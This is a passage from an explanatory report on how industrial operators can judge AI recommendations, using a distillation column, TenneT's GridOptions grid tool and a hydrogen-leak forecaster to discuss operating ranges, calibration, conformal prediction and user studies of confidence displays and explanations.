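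Adhitya and colleagues proposed a follow-up in which participants correct the fault themselves and researchers measure how long the plant stays in an abnormal state. This measure would combine speed and accuracy in one score. Researchers could adapt the study to test recommendations. One group of operators would see only the advice to cut the steam, while another would also see the predicted paths with and without the cut. Some of the advice would have to be wrong, because otherwise operators who accepted all of it would get the best score.

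## Under what conditions does the advice hold?

The forecast for the steam cut assumed that the feed and the reflux stayed the same and that the column would respond as it had in the past. If one of these assumptions is false, the advice can be wrong even with accurate instruments and a model that has a good record. Most of the assumptions behind a recommendation are of six kinds:

| Assumption | Distillation column | Electricity grid |
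|---|---|---|
| Today resembles the training data | The feed rate is one the model has learned from | Power flows look like those of past years |
| Equipment is in service | Both condensers are running | No line has failed since the calculation |
| Forecasts are right | The feed composition for the next hour | Tomorrow's demand, wind and sunshine |
| Limits and goals are the right ones | 0.90% heavy components, low steam use | Line ratings, few switching actions |
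| Other people do what the calculation expects | The unit upstream keeps the feed steady | Neighbouring grids keep to their plans |
| The advice is recent enough | The feed hasn't changed since | No newer forecast has arrived |

### A column outside its operating range

A model's operating range is the set of conditions in which engineers built and tested it and intend its advice to hold. For example, a larger column than the previous one has two condensers to turn the vapour at the top back into liquid. Engineers trained and tested the column's model at feed rates of 80 to 120 tonnes an hour. Today the rate is 130, and one condenser is out of service for cleaning. The AI forecasts 1.00% heavy components in the top product and recommends cutting the steam from 32.5 to 31.0 tonnes an hour, which should bring the figure down to 0.80%.

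Both departures could matter. At high flows, the rising vapour can carry liquid up the column or stop it from running down. Engineers call this flooding, and it makes the separation abruptly worse. Records from 80 to 120 tonnes an hour may not show where flooding begins. With one condenser, less vapour can condense, so the pressure may rise and make the mixture harder to separate.

The advice could still be good. Less steam means less vapour, which relieves both the trays and the remaining condenser, so the cut probably helps. But the operator can't rely on the predicted 0.80%, or on an error rate that engineers measured at lower feed rates. The operator might sensibly make the cut and send a sample to the laboratory soon afterwards.

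To reach that decision, the operator would need a statement like this one:

| Condition | The advice assumes | Now | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed rate | 80–120 t/h | **130 t/h** | Software |
| Condensers | Both in service | **One out** | Software, if the control system records it; otherwise the operator |
| Reflux | Constant | Steady, controller in manual | Software |
| Feed composition | No change for an hour | Tank change possible | The shift planner |
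| Flow from upstream | No change for an hour | Not known | The upstream operator, by phone |
| Product limit | 0.90% | 0.90% in the system | Whoever knows today's order |
| Age of the advice | Under 30 minutes | 5 minutes | Software |

Engineers can have software check some conditions instead of relying on people. If the planner enters tank changes in a schedule that the software can read, nobody has to remember to ask about them. Other facts, such as a colleague's plan to reduce the flow after lunch, may reach the control room only in conversation.

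The statement would be more useful if engineers also wrote down what each violation means for the advice. An operator can act on "Above 120 t/h, the size of the effect is untested", whereas "outside operating range" could mean anything from a slight loss of accuracy to dangerous advice.

### Detecting an unfamiliar state

The simplest test is a range check, which compares each input with the lowest and highest values in the training data. It flags the feed rate of 130 tonnes an hour, and operators can easily understand the result. But a single faulty training record of 140 would widen the range enough for 130 to pass. A range check also misses unusual combinations of normal values.

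Suppose that in the training data the feed averaged 100 tonnes an hour and the steam 25, with standard deviations of 10 and 2.5. Their correlation was 0.95, because operators normally give the column more steam when there is more feed. A feed of 115 with 21.25 tonnes of steam would then be very strange, even though each value is within its own range, because that is the usual steam for a feed of 85.

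Engineers can detect this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the average while allowing for correlation. For two inputs it is

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which each input differs from its average, and ρ is the correlation.

| State | Feed | Steam | Range check | Distance *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
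| Busy but ordinary | 115 t/h | 28.75 t/h | Passes | 1.5 |
| Too little steam for the feed | 115 t/h | 21.25 t/h | Passes | 9.5 |
| Today | 130 t/h | 32.5 t/h | Fails | 3.0 |

If the data follow a bell curve, about 1% of ordinary operation lies beyond a distance of 3.0. Today's state looks only slightly unusual by this measure because the steam is in its normal proportion to the feed. It makes sense to run both checks, since the range check gives a clearer warning than the distance today but a less clear one in the second row.

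The distance test also has weaknesses. With 200 inputs, D² averages 200 in ordinary operation and typically varies by about 20, so the 9 that today's feed and steam contribute would be hard to notice in the total. Engineers can avoid this by calculating distances for small groups of related inputs. The test can also miss an unfamiliar state if a column switches between two products, because a state halfway between the two is close to the overall average even if the column has never run there. Neither test would detect the missing condenser unless its status, or something it affects such as the pressure, is among the inputs.

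A third method compares the learned model with a physical one. Suppose the learned model predicts 0.80% after the steam cut, but a calculation from material and energy balances, with one condenser out, predicts 0.93%. If the two models usually agree within 0.03 points, the software should warn the operator. This method tests whether the unusual conditions affect the answer. But if nobody has entered the condenser outage into the physical model, both models may predict about 0.80%. They may also agree because they use the same faulty analyser. When they disagree, the operator still has to find out which is wrong.

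### Plans for tomorrow's electricity grid

Grid dispatchers often have to judge advice about conditions that don't exist yet. A line is congested when it would carry more power than its limit allows. Dispatchers also plan for the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. To relieve congestion, they can pay power stations to change their output (redispatch) or, at very little cost, reconnect lines inside substations.

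The European day-ahead electricity market ignores grid limits inside a price zone, so grid companies have to find and resolve the resulting overloads afterwards, using day-ahead and intraday forecasts. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) describes this process at two companies where operators still choose grid configurations by experience. That experience is becoming less dependable because wind and solar power can produce flows very different from those operators are used to, as *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) notes. The same change can also take a trained model outside its operating range.

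GridOptions, the tool at the Dutch grid company TenneT, gives dispatchers a set of alternative plans. The first version, which Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, described in December 2024, covered part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. It worked as follows:

1. In the evening, the software takes the forecasts of generation and demand for each hour of the next day.
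2. It calculates the load on every line for all the configurations it considers, using a fast approximation.
3. It keeps configurations that avoid overloads for long periods and links them into plans for the whole day. Different plans favour different aims, such as lower line loads or fewer switching actions.
4. It groups similar plans and selects 20 to 30 that differ in useful ways.
5. It recalculates these with the more accurate program that TenneT uses in operation, and shows the highest load in each hour.

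The dispatcher chooses among the plans and may have information that the calculation lacked. For example, a dispatcher who knows that a substation's switches need a crew on site, and that no crew is free, can pick a plan that does not involve that substation. Offering alternatives therefore protects against some unstated assumptions being wrong, but not against a bad forecast, because every plan relies on the same forecast.

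Producing a new set of plans every evening proved impractical because the calculation was slow and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist, which the software tested against each day's forecast and the team could update about once a month. Familiar plans are easier to judge, but a shortlist drawn from past days may not contain a good plan for a new pattern of flows.

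The developers called the day-ahead data "usually flawed" and proposed retesting the plans on real-time data. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis carried out at TenneT, Koster (2025) reports that operators must search through scattered tools for a remedy when real conditions differ from forecasts. Faster computing should make frequent rechecking easier. According to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026), a new platform has made TenneT's standard security checks at least ten times faster.

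Forecast errors also affect which plan is best. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), researchers from TenneT and elsewhere calculated every optimal plan for one very congested day, within set limits on switching. A plan counted as optimal if no other plan was better on one of four aims without being worse on another. More than 160 million plans qualified, but they offered only 83 distinct trade-offs. Without switching, the highest line load would have reached 144% of the line's limit. One plan kept it to about 80% with five configuration changes, and others kept it below 100% with a single change.

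The calculation treats the forecast as certain, so it counts any plan below 100% as free of overloads. Suppose the simpler plan peaks at 99%. If all flows are 5% higher than forecast, it will peak at 104%, while the more complicated plan will peak at only 84%. A dispatcher can't tell whether the extra switching is worthwhile without knowing how wrong the forecast could be. Groeneveld and colleagues also warn that a load below 100% in their approximation does not show that voltages, stability and protection settings are acceptable.

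Operators can invalidate a good calculation by opening the wrong data. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) breaks the work with GridOptions into 20 steps. In the third and fourth, the operator decides which day and version of the data to use and then selects it, which determines everything on the later screens. Each screen should therefore show when a newer forecast exists.

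Some of a recommendation's assumptions concern other grids. A document from the Dutch regulator ACM describes TenneT's problem with loop flows, which arise in neighbouring price zones and pass through Dutch lines. TenneT cannot control these flows, so a plan for its own substations may fail because of events in another country.

### Missing and disturbed measurements

Closer to real time, dispatchers review the grid every five minutes and look a few hours ahead. Tjhay and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a dispatcher who doesn't accept the AI's recommendation can ask for more information or test other actions in a simulation. They also measured how errors in some of the data affect such recommendations.

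One study tested an AI agent on a small simulated grid. At each five-minute step, there was a set chance of a new fault in one measurement, which either dropped to zero or changed by a random factor. Faults lasted half an hour on average. They affected only the measurements the agent received, not the grid itself.

With a 20% chance of a new fault at each step, the agent kept the grid running for about 95% as long as it did with perfect data. It chose a different action in about 6 of every 1,000 steps, or just under twice a day. But when the action changed, the new one had almost nothing in common with the original. The average similarity was 0.005, on a scale where identical actions score about 1.

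A dispatcher would therefore see mostly sound advice, with an occasional recommendation that bears no relation to the right one. The bad recommendation may look normal, so catching it depends on checking the data. Simple faults, such as a false reading of zero, are the easiest to catch, although zero can be a genuine reading on a line that is switched off.

The effect of deliberate attacks depended on the attacker. One program altered every measurement by up to 10% at each step, but the agent still kept the grid running for more than 90% as long as normal and chose a different action in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 steps. A second attacker, an AI trained to disturb the data at the most damaging moments, cut the survival time to less than 30% of normal. It could set values to zero or to a very large number, or change them by up to 10%. A range check would stop the very large numbers, but many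 of the smaller changes would pass. The tests did not measure how well any check would detect the attacks, and a real grid has far more measurements to compare than the test grid.

### Conditions missing from the calculation

An optimiser can account for only the limits and goals that engineers have given it. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 constraints on switching and finds that only four can go directly into the optimisation it studies. These are the current and voltage limits in the company's own grid, the same limits in adjoining grids, the need to keep the grid connected, and planned outages. The other ten include short-circuit currents, the order of switching, the availability of staff and the procedure for restoring power after a blackout. Software might still check some of these separately, but others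 require data that congestion planners don't have.

Their example shows what can happen when the optimiser lacks such constraints. The optimiser proposed 76 switching actions over 12 simulated hours, alternating between two configurations almost every hour towards the end. The researchers didn't expect operators to accept so much switching. When the researchers held one configuration fixed for the last seven hours, the optimiser's overall cost score rose by at most 0.5%. An operator shown only the original plan could easily have concluded that all the switching was necessary.

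In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) collected missing constraints by showing operators proposed configurations and asking whether they would use them and, if not, why. This method takes little effort, and other industries could copy it. A process engineer could show column operators 20 past recommendations and turn their reasons for refusing into conditions. Operators will only mention conditions that the examples bring to mind, so some examples need to come from unusual days. Operators also have to keep checking the recommendations. The German research project *InnOpTEM* concluded that its optimised plans still needed extensive review, for example of short-circuit currents and of flows shifted into lower-voltage grids.

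The opposite gap, in which designers' knowledge fails to reach operators, is much older. *Model-based explanation of plant knowledge* (Huuskonen, 1997), a Finnish doctoral thesis, drew on studies of power plants, paper and steel mills, and experiments at the CERN physics laboratory. The documents plant staff had described devices in detail but seldom gave the reasons for design choices. In one gas system at CERN, a vent valve largely controlled the pressure in the main loop, but nobody could have learned this from the system's diagram alone.

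Huuskonen gives practical reasons for the gap. Project schedules include no time for recording design decisions, designers are reluctant to document their wrong turns, and much of their expertise is hard to put into words. Designers also tend to focus on normal operation and don't regard plant staff as their customers. The same reasons could apply to developers of AI models today.

The missing reasons matter when an operator reaches a limit. If the screen shows only "80–120 t/h", the operator can't tell whether the column's limit is 120 tonnes an hour because the model has no data above that rate, because the trays flood, or because a pump overheats. In the first case, the operator can run the column faster but should be wary of the advice. In the other two, running it faster puts the column itself at risk.

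### Lists that nobody reads

One objection is that operators won't read a list of assumptions with every recommendation. A power plant operator told Huuskonen's team that operators could deal with an unknown alarm by ignoring it, asking someone or, as a last resort, looking in the manual. A supplier could document every limit, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and operators might still never use the document. The fixed shortlist at TenneT also suggests that operators can't absorb much unfamiliar material each day.

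Software can spare operators most of this reading by monitoring the conditions and reporting only those that are violated or close to it. For the column, it would replace the seven rows with two warnings, about the feed rate and the condenser, plus reminders of the conditions that only people can check. The relevant conditions also change with the state of the plant. Huuskonen gives the example of an oxygen sensor at CERN that was crucial while an experiment was collecting data and irrelevant at other times. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) proposes related features for GridOptions, such as an alert when the tool recommends an action for the first time. It also proposes letting operators enter their own actions and compare them with the tool's.

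The evidence for both the objection and the reply is indirect. The remark about manuals comes from one person and concerns alarms, and the proposals for GridOptions are ideas for future versions. All eight GridOptions users took part in its 2025 evaluation and completed every task, some with help. But the tool never gave poor advice during the evaluation, so the results don't show whether users would notice that an assumption had failed. A direct test would give operators some recommendations that depend on a condition that isn't met, and compare how often they accept them when shown a full list of conditions, only warnings, or neither.

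Reporting only exceptions is risky because a screen without warnings can mean either that all conditions hold or that the software isn't checking them. If the control system doesn't record the condenser's status, the operator will see one warning instead of two and may assume everything else is in order. The display should therefore always list the important conditions it cannot check.

Operators soon stop noticing a warning that never goes away. If the plant starts to run at 130 tonnes an hour every day, the message about the feed rate will always be showing, so engineers have to test the model at the new rate and retrain it if necessary, or switch off the advice until they have done so.

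## How sure is the system, and what is that based on?

Even if every condition behind the advice holds, the column's product probably won't settle at exactly the 0.80% heavy components forecast after the steam cut. The limit is 0.90%, so the operator needs to know whether such forecasts are usually wrong by 0.02 percentage points or by 0.20. Suppose the screen adds "90% confident". That number could come from several sources:

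| Source of confidence | For the steam cut | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy in similar conditions | Forecasts came close after earlier cuts of this size | Changes in the column since then |
| Agreement among models | Separately trained models all forecast about 0.80% | Errors they share, for instance from the same training data |
| Agreement with physics | Material and energy balances also give about 0.80% | Facts missing from both calculations |
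| Sensor quality | The analyser matches the latest laboratory sample | Errors in the model |
| The model's own score | The network outputs a number along with its forecast | Whether that number matches how often the model is right |

An operator who sees only the percentage can't tell which source it came from, but the right response to a low figure depends on the source. If the analyser's readings differ from the laboratory's results, a technician can recalibrate the analyser. If the models' predictions differ because there are few records at this feed rate, recalibration won't help, but a smaller cut might be sensible.

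A percentage also has to be the probability of a clearly defined event. In *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, a master's thesis done at ABB, Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) showed four operators at a Swedish paper mill a prototype that forecast pulp brightness with 42% confidence. Most of them took the 42% as the probability that the forecast would match the outcome. But a brightness forecast hardly ever matches exactly, so the figure means little unless the display shows how close counts as a match. The operators also wanted to know whether the forecast was acceptably near the target, and whether the uncertainty came from limited data, seasonal changes in the wood or poorly calibrated instruments. One of them said he would find it hard to trust the system at all, because the mill seldom calibrates its sensors.

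### Random variation and lack of knowledge

Some of the uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from random variation. The column's feed fluctuates between laboratory samples, so the same readings can lead to slightly different products, and more training data would not change that. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from the limits of the model. If the model was trained on few records at high feed rates, this uncertainty is large at those rates, and test runs there would reduce it.

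Engineers can estimate the two separately by training several models on the same task from different random starting points. Each model gives a forecast, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, of the random scatter it expects around that forecast. The total variance is then

total variance = average of σ² + variance of μ

In this invented example, three models forecast the product after the steam cut on two different days:

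| | Forecasts | Random scatter | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual feed rate | 0.79%, 0.80%, 0.81% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Unusually high feed rate | 0.70%, 0.80%, 0.90% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The last three columns of the table are standard deviations in percentage points. The average forecast is 0.80% on both days. At the usual feed rate, the operator can do little about the uncertainty except leave a margin, perhaps by cutting the steam slightly more. At the high feed rate, it makes sense to look for information first, for instance by asking the process engineer how the column behaved the last time it ran this fast.

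### Checking confidence against outcomes

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Engineers can check it by grouping past forecasts by their stated probability and counting what happened. Suppose the column's system has given the chance that the product will exceed its limit within the hour if nobody acts:

| Stated chance of a breach | Forecasts | Breaches expected | Breaches that happened |
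|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 11 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 16 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 23 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 12 |

The first three rows are well calibrated. In the last row, warnings given at 90% confidence have been right 60% of the time, and that gap is too large to be bad luck. It would be sensible for an operator to treat a 90% warning from this system as a 60% one until the engineers correct it.

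Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. The 210 cases included 62 breaches, so a system that always gave a 30% chance of a breach would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone tell which hours were riskier.

The record may also be biased. The table can include only cases where nobody acted, and operators mostly leave the steam alone when they doubt the forecast. If their doubts are often justified, breaches will be rarer in the table than they would have been across all forecasts if nobody had acted.

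The score a neural network produces with its answer needs this check as much as any other. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, note that the scores of modern networks are not calibrated by default and are at best a rough guide to uncertainty.

The same method works for a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compared 80% intervals from six language models with the effects reported in economic studies. For five of the models, the intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results, which is close enough to 80% for chance to explain the difference. GPT-5.1's intervals contained only 65.3%, so they were too narrow. Wider intervals generally went with larger errors, so their width was some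 guide to which forecasts to doubt.

### An interval from 99 past errors

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a prediction interval. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, and according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), interest in it has exploded in the last ten years or so. It works with any forecasting model and doesn't require access to the model's internals. For the steam cut, engineers would do the following:

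1. Collect 99 past cases in which operators made a similar cut, leaving out any that the developers used to train the model.
2. For each case, record how far the product ended from the forecast, in either direction.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, which is, say, 0.12 points.
4. Add this to today's forecast of 0.80% and subtract it, which gives an interval from 0.68% to 0.92%.

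With *n* past errors ranked from smallest to largest and a permitted failure rate α, the error to use is number (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here *n* is 99 and α is 0.1, which gives 100 × 0.9 = 90. The rule works because today's error, once known, will bring the total to 100. If it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

The interval crosses the 0.90% limit, so the operator can't be certain the cut will solve the problem. But the interval alone doesn't give the probability of a breach, because it doesn't show where in the range the product is likely to end up. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) similarly concludes that the best way for a person to use a set of possible answers is "underdefined".

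Engineers can answer the operator's question by going back to the 99 cases and checking how far above or below the forecast the product ended in each. If it ended more than 0.10 points above the forecast in seven of them, the chance of exceeding 0.90% today is about 7%. A breach costs €10,000 in the earlier example, so the expected loss is about €700, which the operator can weigh against the cost of a larger cut.

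This simple version gives an interval of the same width every day. To make the width vary, engineers can divide each past error by that day's disagreement among the models before sorting. The interval then widens when the models disagree.

### Why drift breaks the guarantee

The 90% guarantee depends on the past and present cases being exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. Today's case must be as likely as any of the others to have the largest error. *Conformalized Super Learner* (2026) describes exchangeability as the method's only requirement for the data, but plants often violate it because equipment wears, deposits build up and suppliers change.

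Suppose the column's trays have worn so that the product now ends 0.10 points higher than it used to for the same forecast. If the errors follow a bell curve, the interval still labeled 90% on the screen will contain the result only about 61% of the time, and nearly all the misses will be on the side that breaches the limit.

Engineers can base the interval on recent errors alone, although a 90% interval needs at least nine errors and is very rough with so few. They can also use versions of the method designed for data that aren't exchangeable. With either approach, they should keep comparing the interval with new results, because a run of misses in one direction is a sign of drift.

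A paper mill operator interviewed for Ljungberg and Kjellberg's thesis had a similar objection to displays of past accuracy. He argued that conditions always change, so the record "would give a false sense of security". He was right about records that predate changes to the plant, but discarding the record altogether would be a mistake, because the alternative is usually a confidence figure with no evidence behind it.

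Two other mistakes can make a record look better than it is. The first is counting one event many times. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* warns that treating several coughs from one patient as independent cases can give misleading results. Similarly, 99 readings taken a minute apart after a single steam cut are closer to one case than to 99, because the column responds slowly.

A second problem is relying on an average across different conditions. If 90% of past cases had a light feed and the interval contained the actual value in 94% of those, it could contain the actual value in only 54% of the heavy-feed cases and still reach 90% overall. An operator with a heavy feed needs to know the 54% figure. Calculating a separate interval for each type of feed would fix this, if there are enough cases of each.

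Conformal prediction also does not remove the need to detect unfamiliar conditions. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* notes that researchers commonly associate the method with ambiguity in the data rather than with a model's lack of knowledge. The method has no past errors to sort for a feed rate at which the column has never run.

### Forecasting a hydrogen leak

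*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a framework that combines several sources of confidence to predict how leaked hydrogen spreads while hydrogen-powered ships refuel. Hydrogen becomes flammable at 4% in air, and an automatic emergency shutdown stops the refuelling if sensors detect that level. The sensors show only the present concentration, and a detailed simulation takes hours. A forecast within seconds would let operators slow the refuelling or turn on ventilation before the shutdown triggers.

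The framework first uses seven neural networks to estimate how fast hydrogen is leaking, based on the first ten seconds of readings from 29 sensors. It averages their estimates, and if the estimates differ widely, the average may be unreliable. It then uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range along with each prediction, to forecast the hydrogen concentration at any point in the space. Separate software checks the sensor data and is meant to flag conditions unlike those in training, though Flehmig and colleagues have yet to build and test that part in detail.

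The models' training and test data came from 22 experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long. When the models were given the true leak rate, their forecasts of hydrogen concentration were wrong by an average of 1.8 percentage points. With the estimated rate, which is all an operator would have, the average error was 2.5 points. The sensors are accurate to about 1 point.

| Stated coverage | Actual coverage | Average width of the interval |
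|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.3% | 4.4 points |
| 80% | 97.4% | 8.4 points |
| 95% | 99.0% | 12.8 points |

The intervals are too wide for their stated coverage, but Flehmig and colleagues argue that this is safer than making them too narrow. An earlier version of the model had narrower intervals that often missed the true value for large leaks. Flehmig and colleagues also consider the final intervals narrow enough to be informative. That seems doubtful close to the shutdown threshold, because the intervals average 12.8 percentage points wide, more than three times the 4% that the operator is trying to stay below. The intervals may be narrower at low concentrations, but the published averages don't show this.

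The evidence for the coverage is also weaker than it looks, because the 14,694 test readings came from only four leaks and the coverage figures seem to be based on the true leak rates. In operation, the second stage uses an estimated rate instead and treats it as exact, so its interval leaves out any error in that estimate. The first stage severely underestimates leaks above 1.0 gram per second, because the training data contained few of them. When a leak is at its worst, the forecast could therefore be too low and its interval falsely reassuring. Disagreement among the seven networks might reveal the problem, and the emergency shutdown works independently of the AI.

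Flehmig and colleagues advise operators to act conservatively when uncertainty is high by triggering a preventive measure. This is good advice for a hydrogen leak, where unnecessary ventilation does little harm and an explosion could kill people. It is harder to apply to the column, where cutting the steam wastes product and leaving it alone risks a breach, so neither choice is clearly the cautious one. The advice also depends on operators understanding the intervals, and the framework has not been tested in a user study. Flehmig and colleagues recommend involving operators in development, or else training them or adding a simple flag for unreliable forecasts.

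### How people respond to stated confidence

The obvious way to use a confidence rating is to accept advice when confidence is high and reject it when confidence is low. This can make decisions worse. Suppose an AI recommends one of two options 100 times, and the other option is right whenever the recommended one is wrong:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right if accepted | Right if rejected |
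|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Low | 40 | 24 | 16 |

An operator who accepts everything is right 75 times. One who rejects all the low-confidence advice is right 67 times, because that advice is right more often than not. Low confidence is a better reason to check advice than to reject it.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) summarises a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on ice forming in flight. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less inclined to follow its advice blindly, but many always disagreed with low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

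The 2024 paper reports a similar result from its own experiment, in which 131 students chose between uncrewed vehicles for 200 simulated missions. The system's advice was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice, and they took longer. Overall, they did no better than the students who saw no confidence rating.

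*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which displayed confidence influenced what people accepted but did not improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. An operator who can check a laboratory sample or ask a colleague in the field is in a better position than those participants. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), however, showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and depart from it when it was wrong. The results may differ because of how well the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones, or because of what other information people had.

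People sometimes give an AI's stated confidence little weight. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a confidence percentage had limited effect on how much participants relied on a model when they also saw its accuracy on test data. The accuracy they observed for themselves more strongly influenced whether they accepted its advice. Relying on observed accuracy is reasonable, but operators see few results to learn from in a plant where the outcome takes hours to appear.

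The experiments closest to fault-finding in a factory gave a more encouraging result. In *Case‐based decision support for fault diagnosis*, Müller, Ullrich and colleagues (2018) asked people to diagnose faults with a simulated system that retrieved solutions from past cases and rated them. The highest-rated case was usually correct but deliberately wrong in some trials. The researchers expected graphical ratings to make people faster and less careful than verbal ones. In two experiments, people with graphical ratings did start with the highest-rated case, but they analysed the situation as thoroughly and diagnosed faults as accurately as with verbal ratings. This held even when the second experiment gave them the strongest incentive to rely on the ratings.

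Müller and colleagues conclude that people are not easily misled into trusting such a system too much. Their result supports a narrower claim, because they compared two ways of displaying a rating, which doesn't show how people would have done without one. A past case may also be easier to check than a percentage, because it describes a fault that the operator can look for.

### Intervals and sets in the hands of trained users

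Experienced professionals can misread an interval. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of staff absences and demand for care with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts for their wards. A shaded band around the forecast line showed the 95% interval. On average, only 25% of the days that participants named as having the most uncertain absence forecasts were correct, compared with 96% of the days they named as needing action. Many participants looked for the highest point of the band instead of its widest part, even though a note explained how to read it.

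The band also lowered the planners' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence can be healthy when a forecast is uncertain, but these planners didn't learn which days to worry about. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another's answer was to schedule spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

Participants found more of the uncertain days when the display also showed past forecasts and outcomes, but everyone saw this version after the plain band, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The paper mill operators were keener on such a view, and all four valued it. Most of them also read the shaded band correctly, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found that some flotation and pulp operators mistook a display of past accuracy for limits to stay within. With only four operators, these results justify only further testing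 of the design.

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of answers, such as two likely causes of a fault, and the set grows when the model is less certain. In Cresswell and colleagues' randomised trial, members of the public identified objects in photographs, emotions in comments and types of names in sentences. Some saw the model's three most likely answers every time. Others saw conformal sets that were just as likely overall to contain the right answer but averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 options. People who saw the conformal sets were more accurate in all three tasks. They may have benefited simply from having fewer wrong options, but a control room operator would benefit from that too.

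Explaining a likelihood may help people more than stating it on a finer scale. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) had participants diagnose simulated spacecraft faults with an AI assistant. Performance fell when the diagnosis was uncertain, but it fell less when the assistant gave numerical likelihoods with detailed justifications instead of likelihoods in words. The researchers changed the numbers and the justifications together, so the experiment can't show which helped.

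For the steam cut, a plain count might work better than a percentage or a band: "In 7 of the last 99 similar cuts, the product ended more than 0.10 points above the forecast. Today that would breach the limit." Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues in which stating uncertainty as frequencies helped people adjust how far they relied on the AI. The display should also give the dates of the 99 cases and mention any known weakness, such as an analyser that nobody has checked against the laboratory this week. *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty* (2025) suggests showing graded information alongside the raw measurements, and using a simple yes-or-no signal where that isn't possible. The count could therefore sit beside the forecast line on the column's trend display, while a plant-wide overview screen would show only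 whether the forecast needs checking.

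## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

Explanations have improved decisions in some experiments, but in others they made no difference or caused new errors. The strongest industrial result comes from a Siemens factory, where workers who could see the location of a suspected defect made fewer mistakes than colleagues who saw only the AI's score. Most other experiments took place outside engineering or with students.

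### How to test an explanation

In a fair test, two groups get the same advice, but only one also gets an explanation. Otherwise, researchers can't separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the advice. Some of the advice must be wrong, and researchers must score responses to right and wrong advice separately. They also need to know how well the AI would have done alone.

Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations for the distillation column and 80 of them are right. To keep the example simple, refusing wrong advice always counts as a right decision. The results are invented:

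| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice refused (of 20) | All advice accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 12 | 68 | 72 |
| Explanation A | 72 | 6 | 86 | 78 |
| Explanation B | 68 | 18 | 70 | 86 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 100 | 80 |

Explanation A raises the number of right decisions from 72 to 78, which looks like a success if researchers count nothing else. But operators who see it catch half as many errors as before, and the plant would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Explanation B gives the best result because operators reject advice in the right cases, although it hardly changes how often they accept it.

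People improve on the AI alone when they catch more of its errors than they introduce:

(1 − p) × w > p × r

Here *p* is the share of advice that is right, *w* is the share of wrong advice that people refuse, and *r* is the share of right advice that they refuse. Rearranged, the condition is w/r > p/(1 − p), so the more accurate the AI is, the harder it is to improve on it by overruling it. If the AI is right 80% of the time, people must be more than four times as likely to refuse a wrong recommendation as a right one. If it is right 97.5% of the time, they must be more than 39 times as likely.

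The formula weights all errors equally, although errors in a plant are rarely equally serious. Researchers can score decisions most easily in a simulator because it can run both the accepted and the rejected option from the same starting point.

### Why agreement, trust and satisfaction can mislead

Explanation A shows the problem with measuring agreement, and the same problem has occurred with real participants. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people follow the advice more often but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Accuracy still improved, as it usually does when people follow a mostly reliable system more closely.

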